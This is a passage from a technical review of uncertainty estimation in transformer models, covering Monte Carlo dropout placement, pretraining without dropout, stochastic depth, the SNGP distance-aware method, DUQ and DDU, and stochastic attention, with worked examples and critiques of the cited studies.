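A mask on the attention weights cuts links between tokens. If "lost" draws most of its information from "card" and the mask removes that weight, "lost" gets nothing from "card" in that attention step, though the information may still arrive through another of the attention steps that a layer usually runs side by side. The mask also changes how much a token receives in total. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the dropout rate is 0.1. Ordinary dropout divides the surviving weights by 0.9, so they add up to 0.44 if the largest is missing and 1.11 if none is. In both cases the sum is not 1, so the attention step no longer computes a proper average. *DropAttention* (2019) rescales the surviving weights so that they add up to 1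 again, and reports better text classification from training this way.

A dropout mask on a sub-layer's output does less damage because it zeroes only part of the update that the sub-layer adds. The residual connection still carries the sub-layer's input forward.

A mask on h is applied after the network has processed the message, so all the passes share the same h and differ only in which of its entries they drop.

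Placement also matters in larger models. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) used dropout to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model artificially uncertain, then trained probes, small classifiers that read hidden vectors, to detect that uncertainty. The probes performed better with dropout in the attention layers than in the feed-forward layers, especially when they were applied before the model had answered. The paper suggests that noise resembles real uncertainty more closely if it enters early and the rest of the model then processes it normally. This explanation is only partly convincing, because attention and feed-forward layers alternate throughout the model. Some methods vary the dropout rate by location, such as *UAT-LITE* (2026), which uses 0.1 for embeddings, 0.2 for attention and 0.3 for feed-forward layers.

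### All layers or only the last

Applying dropout only at the last layer saves nearly all the extra computation. Shelmanov, Tsymbalov and colleagues (2021), in *How Certain is Your Transformer?*, tested whether it also works. Their main model was ELECTRA-base, a 110-million-parameter successor to Google's text model BERT. Its body has 37 dropout layers, one for the embeddings and three in each of its 12 transformer layers.

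They fine-tuned it to judge whether a film review is positive, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether a sentence is grammatical. They then ran 20 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1 and measured how well the uncertainty scores picked out the model's mistakes. AUROC here compares the model's wrong answers with its right ones, instead of OOD inputs with familiar ones. The first row gives the AUROC of the ordinary softmax probability, in percent, and the other rows give the change from it:

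| Uncertainty score | Sentiment | Paraphrase | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, dropout off | 79.7 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| Last layer only, top averaged probability | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Last layer only, mutual information | −5.0 | −5.6 | −3.9 |
| All layers, top averaged probability | +3.2 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| All layers, mutual information | +5.2 | +7.5 | +2.8 |

Dropout in the last layer made error detection worse. A likely reason is that if the earlier layers encode a sentence incorrectly, every pass starts from the same faulty encoding, so their predictions differ little.

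Dropout in all layers helped on every task, and much of the gain came from averaging the probabilities across passes and taking the highest. On the grammar task, mutual information gave no further gain. The gains were smaller for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, where mutual information gave an improvement of 1.1 to 2.4 points.

As a compromise, Shelmanov and colleagues also tried masking only the last layer, choosing masks whose surviving units are weakly correlated so that the passes differ more. With ELECTRA, this gained up to 3.2 points on sentiment and 2.1 on paraphrases, but nothing on grammar. It added less than 10% to the running time, while 20 passes through all layers took about 20 times as long as a single pass.

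Later work has often used the all-layers approach, including *Uncertainty estimation for time series classification* (2024), which classifies variable stars. But Shelmanov and colleagues tested only familiar kinds of text, so their results concern ordinary mistakes, not OOD inputs. They also trained the sentiment model on 2% of the available data to simulate a shortage of labels.

### When the noisy passes lose accuracy

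An uncertainty estimate is less attractive if producing it makes the answers worse. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) tested for this in 19 transformers with about 4 million to 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned each model to answer true or false to two kinds of item. Items in what they call the memory task pair a question and a short passage with a right or wrong answer, and items in what they call the reasoning task pair the start of an everyday scene with a right or wrong continuation. They ran 100 passes at each of five dropout settings.

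At the usual dropout rate of 0.1, accuracy fell in 10 of the 19 models. The largest drop was in roberta-base-squad2, a version of the text model RoBERTa already trained to answer questions. Its accuracy fell from 0.735 to 0.497, which is no better than guessing. ALBERT's accuracy fell from 0.640 to 0.489 and DeBERTa-v3-base's from 0.800 to 0.700.

Caiado and Hahsler suspect that specialised models have brittle representations, and advise against using MC dropout on them. Their results only weakly support this, because four of the five worst-affected models are general-purpose. The collapse of roberta-base-squad2 is also suspiciously complete for a dropout rate that is common in training. The standard deviation of its accuracy across passes was 0.031, close to the 0.035 expected from pure guessing on 200 items. A second training run would show whether the collapse is typical of the model or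 an accident.

Averaged over all 19 models, accuracy on each kind of item was:

| Dropout rates | "Memory" | "Reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.804 | 0.508 |
| 0.1 everywhere | 0.792 | 0.492 |
| 0.6 in attention, 0.1 in feed-forward | 0.588 | 0.479 |
| 0.1 in attention, 0.6 in feed-forward | 0.538 | 0.494 |
| 0.6 everywhere | 0.533 | 0.497 |

A dropout rate of 0.1 reduced the average model's accuracy only slightly, while a rate of 0.6 in either place ruined accuracy on the memory task. On the reasoning task, the models scored at chance even without dropout (0.5, because half the items are true and half are false), so they had no above-chance accuracy to lose. This weakens Caiado and Hahsler's conclusion that reasoning is much more robust to dropout than memory.

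The scoring is a more serious limitation for anyone choosing an uncertainty method. Caiado and Hahsler computed the accuracy of each pass separately and averaged the 100 results, whereas MC dropout averages the probabilities and then chooses a label. Suppose three passes give the correct label probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. One pass in three is wrong, but the average is 0.7, so the final label is correct. The accuracy of the averaged predictions could therefore be higher than the figures in the table.

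The experiment also measures stability without testing whether the uncertainty is informative, meaning whether the passes disagreed more on the items that the model got wrong. Stability isn't always good. GPT-Neo, a small text generator, had the same accuracy on every pass to three decimal places. If its answers never change, disagreement between passes can't be used to detect errors. The same result would also appear if dropout had never been active.

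The study is also small, with a single split of 800 training items and 200 test items, so a difference of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance.

### Networks that never trained with dropout

Dropout layers have no effect at a rate of zero, but anyone with access to the code can raise the rate after training. The resulting spread in predictions is hard to interpret. Suppose two hidden units both output 1 on some input. One network gives them weights of 1 and 1, and another gives them weights of 10 and −8, so both networks predict 2. At a dropout rate of 0.1 with independent masks, the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.47 for the first network and 4.3 for the second. Training with dropout penalises this spread and would push the second network's weights towards those of the first. Without dropout, only weight decay discourages such large opposing weights. The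 spread may therefore depend more on which weights the network uses to produce its prediction than on how well the data support it.

The Bayesian argument fails here too, because it applies only to networks trained with dropout.

*Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports more favourable results. It adds dropout to trained networks that predict numbers, such as the number of people in a photograph, and finds that the uncertainty estimates can be competitive after suitable rescaling. A single scale factor can correct the overall size of the spread, but it doesn't change which inputs have the largest spread, so it can't help if those are the wrong inputs.

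The question matters because dropout has become less common in language models. *STLM Engineering Report* (Hillier, Guertler and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-2 used a rate of 0.1 throughout, while Llama-2 and most other modern large models use none. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested whether leaving it out is a good idea. They trained BERT to fill in missing words and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) to predict the next word. They trained each kind of model without dropout and with dropout at rates of up to 0.3. Some Pythia models had dropout only for the first 35% of training.

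The models without dropout did better on every measure. They predicted held-out text better, more often gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, and answered questions better after fine-tuning. They were only marginally better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout only early in training also did worse than using none. In the larger Pythia model, higher dropout rates slowed learning more.

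The likely explanation is that dropout prevents overfitting, which is less of a risk when a model sees each text only once. The model can't lower its loss by memorising earlier examples, since they don't come back. Dropout still has a drawback, because each step trains only part of the network, on a noisy signal.

Dropout can help when a model sees the same data repeatedly. Hillier and colleagues trained language models of about 50 million parameters. On Simple English Wikipedia, a small collection that the models overfitted, a dropout rate of 0.1 improved perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 2.26 to 1.88. On a much larger collection of web pages, the same rate made perplexity slightly worse, from 2.29 to 2.34.

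Liu and colleagues did not test MC dropout, but their result gives developers who want the best language model a reason to pretrain without dropout, and MC dropout's usual justification depends on training with it. Fine-tuning with dropout may offer a way round this. A bank with a few thousand labelled messages would go through them several times, and dropout is useful in that situation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their BERT models with dropout at 0.1 or 0.15, including those pretrained without it. Their experiments don't show whether a few rounds of fine-tuning are enough to make the spread meaningful.

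Liu and colleagues also tested how easily one can edit facts stored in BERT. One of two editing methods worked better on the models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. If so, a network trained without dropout may keep fewer copies, and a mask at test time could erase a fact that the network has learned well.

### A favourable case from radiology

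Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, report better results with MC dropout. They fine-tuned DINOv2, a vision transformer with about 21 million parameters, on 137,593 chest X-rays to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around a lung. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens.

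For each test image, they ran one ordinary pass and 30 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1, with masks throughout the transformer and in front of the output layer. They took the prediction from the ordinary pass and used the other 30 only to measure the spread, so this design avoids the loss of accuracy that Caiado and Hahsler observed.

The confidence of the ordinary prediction detected the classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.74. Adding the spread raised this to 0.77, a gain of 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033), which is small but unlikely to be chance.

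The spread also changed during training, falling for the first 20 to 30 rounds and then rising again as the classifier began to overfit, even though many predictions stayed close to 0 or 1. Classifiers trained on more images had a smaller spread, which seems to answer Osband's objection that a fixed dropout rate doesn't respond to the amount of data. But Hauke and colleagues compared classifiers after equal numbers of rounds, and a round on the full data contains about a thousand times as many training steps as one on the smallest subset, so the smaller spread could come from more data, longer training or both.

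They then passed the results for 500 patients to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which could accept each finding or order a further check. The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when given the raw predictions and spreads, and 79% when a simple statistical model first converted those numbers into a flag reading "elevated risk" or "normal". Among findings with above-median spread, the share that the agent wrongly accepted fell from 8.5% to 2.7% with the flag.

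That last improvement came from changing how the dropout information was presented, not from MC dropout itself, because the agent had the information in both cases. The agent also became more cautious, ordering checks on 84% of these findings instead of 66% and accepting 16% instead of 34%. Caution doesn't explain the whole improvement, because the error rate among accepted findings also fell, from about 25% to 17%.

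All the images come from one hospital. Hauke and colleagues don't compare MC dropout with an ensemble or test it on unfamiliar kinds of image. They also don't say whether dropout was on during fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the result supports using MC dropout in networks trained with dropout or injecting dropout into networks trained without it.

### Skipping whole layers

Residual connections allow a coarser kind of noise. If F(x) is the correction that a block of layers adds to its input x, stochastic depth computes

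output = x + b × F(x) / (1 − p)

where b is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. When b is 0, the input passes through unchanged, as if the block weren't there. With 12 blocks and p = 0.1, a pass skips 1.2 blocks on average, and 28% of passes skip none. Engineers introduced this as a training method for very deep networks. Monte Carlo stochastic depth keeps it on at test time and compares the passes, as MC dropout does.

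In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) give stochastic depth a Bayesian justification much like Gal and Ghahramani's for dropout, but with distributions over whole blocks instead of single units. The KL term is again ill-defined for this kind of distribution, so they use weight decay in its place. They describe the training objective as a practical proxy for variational inference rather than an exact case of it.

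They compared the two methods on three object detectors, which find and label things in photographs. One of them, RT-DETRx, contains a transformer. Each method ran 20 passes at a rate of 0.2:

| RT-DETRx | MC dropout | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.463 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| Brier score × 1,000 (lower is better) | 5.07 | 6.08 |
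| Accuracy–rejection score (higher is better) | 0.726 | 0.784 |

The accuracy–rejection score measures how much accuracy improves as one discards the most uncertain detections, though it also depends on the accuracy before any are discarded. Stochastic depth ranked its detections better but lost some accuracy, and the two calibration measures give different results for which method was better calibrated. Müller and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same photographs they used for these scores, so small differences mean little.

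They also placed the noise in convolutional blocks that process the image before it reaches the transformer part of RT-DETRx, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about skipping a transformer's own layers. Noise in the later blocks worked best in RT-DETRx, but in Faster R-CNN, another detector, MC dropout did better with noise in the earlier blocks. The result for RT-DETRx doesn't contradict Shelmanov and colleagues' finding about the last layer, because much of the detector still comes after the noise.

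Both methods responded weakly to drawings, cartoons and tattoos of familiar objects. RT-DETRx lost 69% of its detection accuracy on tattoos, but its entropy rose only slightly.

Perhaps the most useful finding for anyone starting from a pretrained model is that it needs fine-tuning with dropout switched on. Müller and colleagues fine-tuned already trained detectors this way. After minimal fine-tuning, the models tolerated dropout rates of only about 0.01. After 20 rounds, RT-DETRx could work with a rate of 0.2.

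## How can a transformer be trained to notice inputs far from its training data?

In MC dropout, nothing ties the spread of the predictions to how far an input lies from the training data. Designers can build that tie into the network instead. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, proposed SNGP, the best-known design of this kind. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, extended the theory and the experiments. (Jeremiah Liu, the first author of both papers, is not the Liu who tested dropout in pretraining.)

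### The best prediction in the worst case

The theory treats prediction as a game against nature. The training data provide information about the labels of familiar inputs but none about the labels of unfamiliar ones. The theory therefore assumes that, on unfamiliar inputs, nature sees the classifier's prediction and then picks the label that maximizes the classifier's loss.

With three labels, giving each a probability of one third minimizes the worst-case Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. If the classifier predicts 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and the second label is correct, the error is 0.9² + 0.95² + 0.05², or about 1.72. If it gives each label a third, the error is about 0.67 whichever label is correct. Any uneven prediction gives some label less than a third, and the error is higher than 0.67 when that label is correct.

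On familiar inputs the data have already settled how the labels behave, so the classifier should keep its own prediction. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, which means the two problems have separate solutions, and the best overall prediction is a mixture:

prediction = P(familiar) × model's own prediction + P(unfamiliar) × even split

If the model gives "lost card" a probability of 0.9 and the message has a 50% chance of being familiar, the mixture gives 0.62. Liu and colleagues prove this for a family of scores that includes the Brier score and the log-likelihood. The result does not hold for ECE, which has no unique best prediction.

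The proof assumes the worst case, but bank customers aren't trying to make the classifier fail. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in a footnote, along with the assumption that the labels have quite different meanings. If a classifier trained on trucks and other objects sees a pickup truck, leaning towards "truck" makes more sense than giving every label the same probability.

The proof also takes P(familiar) as given. The 2020 paper acknowledges this. Its purpose was to show that a good prediction has to depend on that probability, and it doesn't offer the formula as an algorithm. Football commentary raises a further difficulty because none of the bank's labels is correct for it. Nature then has no label to pick and the Brier score is undefined, so the even split is only a convention for declining to answer.

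### From familiarity to distance

Liu and colleagues argue that a model must estimate how far an input lies from the training data to judge whether the input is familiar. They call a model distance aware if some measure of its uncertainty, such as entropy or variance, is a monotonic function of that distance. They describe distance awareness as a necessary condition for the best worst-case prediction, but this claim is looser than the theorem, which requires only P(familiar), and a model might estimate that in some other way.

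The formal definition measures an input's distance from the training data as its average distance to all the training examples, and the 2020 paper squares those distances. Suppose half the data sit at 0 and half at 10. The average squared distance is 50 at either cluster but 25 at the midpoint, so a model that followed the definition would be most certain at the midpoint, where there is no data. Without squaring, the average distance is 5 at both clusters and everywhere between them. SNGP avoids this problem because it doesn't follow the definition literally and instead uses a Gaussian process, which responds mainly to nearby examples.

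An ordinary output layer's predictions depend instead on how far the hidden vector h lies from the boundaries between labels. Liu and colleagues recommend using this distance to find ambiguous cases when all inputs resemble the training data, and using distance from the training data when some inputs may not.

A distance-aware classifier needs two things. Its output layer has to respond to distances between hidden vectors, and its hidden layers have to keep those distances meaningful. For the hidden layers, the requirement is a pair of bounds:

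L₁ × input distance ≤ hidden distance ≤ L₂ × input distance

with L₁ above zero. The upper bound stops a trivial change to the input from moving h a long way. The lower bound stops two different inputs from ending up in the same place.

### A Gaussian process with one training point

SNGP's Gaussian process uses the covariance function

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

which is 1 when two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate. Before any data arrive, the output at every point has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

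Now observe the output at one point, without noise. At a distance d from it, the variance falls from 1 by the square of the covariance:

variance = 1 − exp(−d²/2)² = 1 − exp(−d²)

The expected output is the observed value times exp(−d²/2). If the observed value is a logit of 4 in a choice between two labels, the results are:

| Distance from the training point | Variance | Expected logit | Probability from that logit |
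|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 2.43 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Far from the training data, the logit returns to 0 and the probability to one half, which is the even split that the worst-case argument supports.

The Gaussian process also becomes more uncertain in the gaps between training points. Halfway between two training points 4 units apart, the variance is 0.96, while at the points themselves it is zero. Foong and colleagues proved that MC dropout in a network with one hidden layer cannot produce this pattern.

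### Building SNGP

SNGP makes two changes to a network with residual connections. The first constrains the hidden layers. A residual block computes x + g(x), where g(x) is a correction such as a weight matrix W followed by a simple non-linear function. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. At every training step, the software estimates this norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by W and its transpose so that the most stretched direction comes to dominate. If the estimate exceeds a limit c, the software scales W down to bring its norm to c. For example, if the estimate is 3.8 and the limit is 0.95, it divides every entry of W by four.

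Suppose the limit ensures that the corrections for two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most αd. The corrections can then decrease or increase the distance by at most αd, so the block's outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart.

The other change replaces the output layer with a Gaussian process. An exact one has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every training example, at a cost that grows with the cube of their number. For 10,000 messages that is on the order of a trillion operations, and the hidden vectors change throughout training. SNGP approximates the process with random Fourier features, which convert h into D new numbers:

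Φ(h) = √(2/D) × cos(−W_L h + b_L)

The software draws the entries of W_L from a standard Gaussian and those of b_L uniformly between 0 and 2π, then freezes them. Each feature is a wave across the hidden space with a random direction and frequency. Two nearby vectors have almost the same phase in most waves, so the products of their features add up to nearly 1. For two distant vectors, the phases are unrelated and the products cancel. On average, the sum equals exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), the covariance function above. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 features for images and 2,048 for text.

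Each label's logit is now Φ·β, where β is a vector of learned weights, and ordinary training fits β together with the rest of the network. To get a variance, SNGP treats β as uncertain and approximates its posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained value (a Laplace approximation). With two labels, the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ is

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Φ_i Φ_iᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples, p_i is the predicted probability for example i and I is the identity matrix. The software adds up these terms in the last round of training, or keeps a running average of them, and inverts the matrix once.

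Each training example reduces the variance for inputs with similar features. With n identical training messages on which the model predicts 0.5, the variance for that message is about 1/(1 + 0.25n), which is 0.5 for four messages and 0.04 for 100. Dropout at a fixed rate does not ensure that uncertainty shrinks as relevant data accumulate.

However, the factor p(1 − p) is small when the model is confident. It is 0.25 at a prediction of 0.5 but about 0.01 at 0.99, so 100 messages that the model has learned almost perfectly would reduce the variance only to about 0.5. The 2020 experiments start the sum from 0.001 instead of 1, mainly for numerical stability, but this also gives such small contributions more influence.

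To classify a new message, SNGP then does the following:

1. Run the network once to get h, and compute Φ(h).
2. Compute each logit, Φ·β, and its variance, ΦᵀΣΦ.
3. Draw a set of logits at random from these means and variances, apply the softmax, and average the result over ten such draws.

The draws take little compute because they don't rerun the network. On BERT, Liu and colleagues measured 17 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 10 for the ordinary model and 86 for ten passes of MC dropout.

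The 2022 paper replaces the draws with a formula that divides each logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the logit's variance, before the softmax. Even at the maximum v of 1, the divisor is only 1.18, so most of the drop in confidence in the one-point example comes from the expected logit returning to zero. The variance matters more if the process has a larger overall scale, which Liu and colleagues fit on held-out data. They compare this scale to the temperature in temperature scaling and report that it has little effect on OOD detection because it multiplies all the variances equally.

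How one reads the output matters as well. The softmax gives roughly even probabilities both when all the logits are near zero and when they are all high. For image OOD detection, the 2020 paper instead used a score that depends on the size of the logits:

u = K / (K + Σ_k exp(z_k))

K is the number of labels. A message that might mean either of two intents, with logits of 4, 4 and 0, has a u of 0.03. A message far from all the training data, with three logits of 0, has a u of 0.5. The top softmax probabilities, 0.50 and 0.33, separate the two cases less clearly.

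### Two moons and feature collapse

The two-moons experiment illustrates both changes using points in a plane. Each of the two labels has 500 training points arranged in a crescent. A third cluster, off to one side, appears only at test time. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 12 residual layers of 128 units. They compared SNGP with MC dropout (ten passes), an ensemble of ten networks, and a reference Gaussian process applied directly to the coordinates.

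The reference process had low uncertainty near the crescents and high uncertainty everywhere else, and SNGP came close to this. MC dropout and the ensemble had high uncertainty only near the boundary between the two labels. Their uncertainty was low far from the data, including on the unfamiliar cluster.

An ensemble can flag an unfamiliar input only if its members disagree about it. If they all draw the boundary between classes in about the same place, they give the same confident label to a point far from that boundary. In Djupskås and colleagues' regression test, pooled networks did become less certain away from the data, because predicted numbers can drift apart without limit. Two classifiers that both give a label a probability of 0.99 can't diverge in this way, because probabilities can't exceed 1.

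The comparison favours SNGP in some respects. The dropout rate was 0.01, so each pass dropped an average of 1.3 of the 128 units in a layer. The main figure of the 2020 paper plots the variance of the logits for the Gaussian process models, but for MC dropout and the ensemble it plots how close the averaged probability is to one half. When Liu and colleagues plotted the probability-based measure for every method, the decision boundary affected the Gaussian process models more strongly too. The 2022 version uses one probability-based measure for every method, and SNGP is still closest to the reference. Neither measure captures disagreement between ensemble members separately from their average.

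Liu and colleagues also tested a network with the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalization. Its uncertainty still depended strongly on the boundary, which they attribute to feature collapse, in which the hidden layers map familiar and unfamiliar inputs to nearly the same vector. Training rewards a network only for separating the labels, so the network may discard information that makes no difference to the label.

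Suppose the word "lost" is enough to identify the lost-card messages in the bank's training data. The network may then give "City lost last night" almost the same hidden vector as "I lost my card last night". The output layer receives only that vector, so no output layer can tell the two sentences apart. SNGP therefore constrains the hidden layers as well.

### How much distance survives

The bounds for one residual block multiply from block to block. After B blocks, the distance between two inputs is at least (1 − α)^B and at most (1 + α)^B times what it was. With 12 blocks:

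| α | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹² | 2,200 |

At α = 0.9, two inputs one unit apart could end up a trillionth of a unit apart without breaking the guarantee. If one of them were the training point in the one-point example, the variance at the other would be about 10⁻²⁴, which is nearly as bad as feature collapse. At α = 1, which the theorem as stated allows, the lower bound is zero.

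These are worst cases. To reach the lower bound, every block would have to cancel nearly as much of the difference as it can, and a trained network may never come close to that. In that case, the protection comes from how the network happens to behave rather than from the theorem.

A small α gives a useful bound but limits how much each block can change its input, so the network learns less. Liu and colleagues recommend the smallest limit c that preserves the original model's accuracy. For their image network they set c to 6, and at that value the argument gives no lower bound. They say this raises the question of whether some other mechanism is at work. Also, in the 2022 image benchmarks, the Gaussian process layer alone produced most of the improvement in OOD detection.

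The theorem requires the input and the hidden representation to have the same number of dimensions. A text classifier doesn't satisfy this, because it keeps one summary vector and ignores the other tokens' final vectors. Two messages that differ only in the ignored vectors have the same h. Liu and colleagues concede that strict preservation of distance is "both impossible and likely undesirable", because a classifier has to discard some information to generalise well.

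It also matters which distance the layers preserve. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one token but reverses the meaning, and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every token. According to the 2022 paper, a bound on the surface distance still gives a looser bound on the distance in meaning. If two sentences are ten times further apart in meaning than on the surface, the lower bound in terms of meaning is ten times smaller. But this factor varies between pairs of sentences, so the result doesn't give one useful constant for all text.

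Other training methods can teach a network which differences between inputs matter. Data augmentation, for example, adds altered copies of the training inputs and labels them according to whether the alteration changes the answer. Liu and colleagues expect this to preserve meaningful distances near the training data better than spectral normalization, which applies everywhere but treats all directions alike.

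### Does the guarantee cover attention?

The guarantee depends on a constant α that limits how much each correction can change relative to a change in its input. A function with any such limit is called Lipschitz. For a weight matrix, the limit is its spectral norm. Attention is harder to limit because it computes its weights from the same inputs it applies them to.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. To see why, suppose three tokens are represented by the numbers 0, s and −s, and all the learned weights are 1. The first token's product with every token is 0, so it attends to all three equally and its output is their average, 0. If its value rises slightly above 0, it attends more to s and less to −s, and its output changes by about 1/3 + 2s²/3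 times as much as the input. That factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The learned weights are the same in each case, so limiting them does not limit the factor.

Real inputs are bounded, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out, and on a bounded set attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. But SNGP's lower bound requires a constant below 1. The rate in the example already reaches 1 at s = 1, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds for attention grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the inputs.

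Kim and colleagues propose a version of attention that is Lipschitz for inputs of any size. It sets the attention weights by the distance between tokens instead of their dot product, and uses the same matrix to transform both tokens being compared. One could bring the Lipschitz constant below 1 by scaling down the attention output, but the reduction may have to be large. For a message of 32 tokens, 12 parallel attention steps of width 64 and weight matrices with a spectral norm of 1, their formula gives an upper bound on the constant of about 20. Guaranteeing α = 0.9 from this bound would mean shrinking the output more than twentyfold, though the true constant may be smaller than the bound.

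SNGP's experiments with BERT did not test any of this. An appendix to the 2020 paper states that Liu and colleagues applied spectral normalization, with a limit of 0.95, only to the pooler, a single dense layer that processes the summary vector after the last transformer layer. They left the transformer layers unchanged because, they argued, pretraining already makes BERT good at preserving distance, and further constraints might harm its accuracy and calibration. They offer no measurements of distance to support this.

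The pooler has no residual connection, so even there the limit only sets an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch distances and does not prevent it from collapsing them. BERT's layers also differ from the theorem's residual blocks because a normalisation step follows each addition and removes differences in overall scale.

SNGP detected unfamiliar requests better than the ordinary BERT classifier in these experiments. The guarantee can't explain this improvement, which must come from some combination of the Gaussian process layer, the limit on the pooler and whatever distances pretraining preserved.

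### DUQ and DDU

Two related methods also run the network once and use the hidden vector to estimate how familiar an input is. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives each label a centroid, a typical point in the hidden space. A label's score falls as exp(−d²/2), where d is the input's distance from the label's centroid in suitable units. If a line of football commentary lies 3 units from all three of the bank's centroids, each label scores about 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, these scores can all be low at once.

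DUQ discourages feature collapse with a penalty in the training loss instead of a limit on the weights. This two-sided penalty applies when the output responds either too strongly or too weakly to small changes in the input. Liu and colleagues object that in a residual network it can push each block's correction towards zero, so that the block merely copies its input. The 2022 paper adds that the penalty can make training unstable and that centroid-based networks are hard to train with many labels. For that reason, its comparison replaced DUQ's centroids with SNGP's output layer and did not test the original method.

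Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax layer. Gillis and Trappenberg describe it as a method based on feature density, which is how densely the training data fill the region of hidden space around a new input. DDU trains a network with spectral normalization, then fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training data's hidden vectors. A low density indicates that an input is unfamiliar, while the softmax probabilities still indicate which familiar inputs are ambiguous.

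SNGP's output layer is part of the network during training and changes its predictions, whereas DDU's density model is fitted afterwards and leaves the predictions unchanged. DDU's method therefore also works on a classifier that wasn't trained for it, though nothing in that classifier's training would have discouraged feature collapse.

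## How can attention and expert routing learn to represent uncertainty?

SNGP, DUQ and DDU use the hidden vector h at the end of the network to estimate how familiar an input is. Other designs add randomness inside the transformer's layers, either in the attention step or in the router, the part of some large models that selects which sub-networks process a token. This randomness carries through to the output, as it does with the usual dropout mask, but here training can adjust its size, which in some designs also depends on the input.

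### From a fixed average to a random one

An attention step computes three vectors for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax turns the scores, divided by a constant τ, into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

a_j = exp(q·k_j / τ) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i / τ)

output = Σ_j a_j v_j

In ordinary attention, the same sentence always gives the same weights and the same output. If the weights are random, the output can vary. Suppose only two tokens matter, their values are single numbers v₁ and v₂, and the weight on the first has a standard deviation of s. The output then has a standard deviation of s × |v₁ − v₂|. With s = 0.2, that is 0.8 if the values are 5 and 1, and zero if both are 3.

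So the spread depends on how much it matters which token the model attends to. The formula has no term for the training data, so random attention will reliably flag unfamiliar inputs only if something makes s or the gap between the values larger for those inputs.

The simplest method adds Gaussian noise to the attention scores before the softmax. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) does this in a model that predicts electricity demand. Training adjusts a single noise scale, which starts at 0.01, along with the weights. Adding the noise reduced the continuous ranked probability score, a measure of error for predicted distributions, by 4.8%. The model already had MC dropout and random weights in other layers, so the result supports using noisy attention with dropout, not in place of it. The noise scale is also the same for every input, so it does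 not increase for unfamiliar ones.

Such noise can also be added outside attention. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) makes the network's activation functions random and compares this with MC dropout and other methods on image tasks. It reports better uncertainty estimates in most settings, including some with a vision transformer, but not on MiniImageNet.

### Sampling attention through learned centroids

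In *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*, Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021) sample the attention weights. Picking one token at random would make the output change abruptly, so they use the Gumbel-softmax trick, a smooth substitute closely related to concrete dropout.

For each token, the software draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, computes g = −log(−log u), and adds g to the token's score. Choosing the token with the highest total would select each token with exactly its softmax probability. The trick replaces this choice with a softmax:

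â_j = exp((score_j + g_j) / τ) / Σ_i exp((score_i + g_i) / τ)

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 and τ = 1, ordinary attention gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the draws of g are −0.5, 1.2 and 0.3, the weights become 0.30, 0.61 and 0.09, so the second token receives more weight than the first.

A larger τ reduces the noise's effect. At τ = 40, the network can learn scores of 80, 40 and 0, which give the same ordinary weights as before. But τ also divides the noise, so the same three draws now give weights of 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09.

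Pei and colleagues found that this kind of random attention involved a trade-off between good accuracy on familiar text and a useful amount of spread. Their hierarchical version adds a second random step. The model learns a set of centroids, vectors of the same size as a key. Each key attends to the centroids, with Gumbel noise and a temperature τ₁, and the resulting weighted average of centroids replaces the key. The queries then attend to the tokens through these new keys, again with noise and a temperature τ₂.

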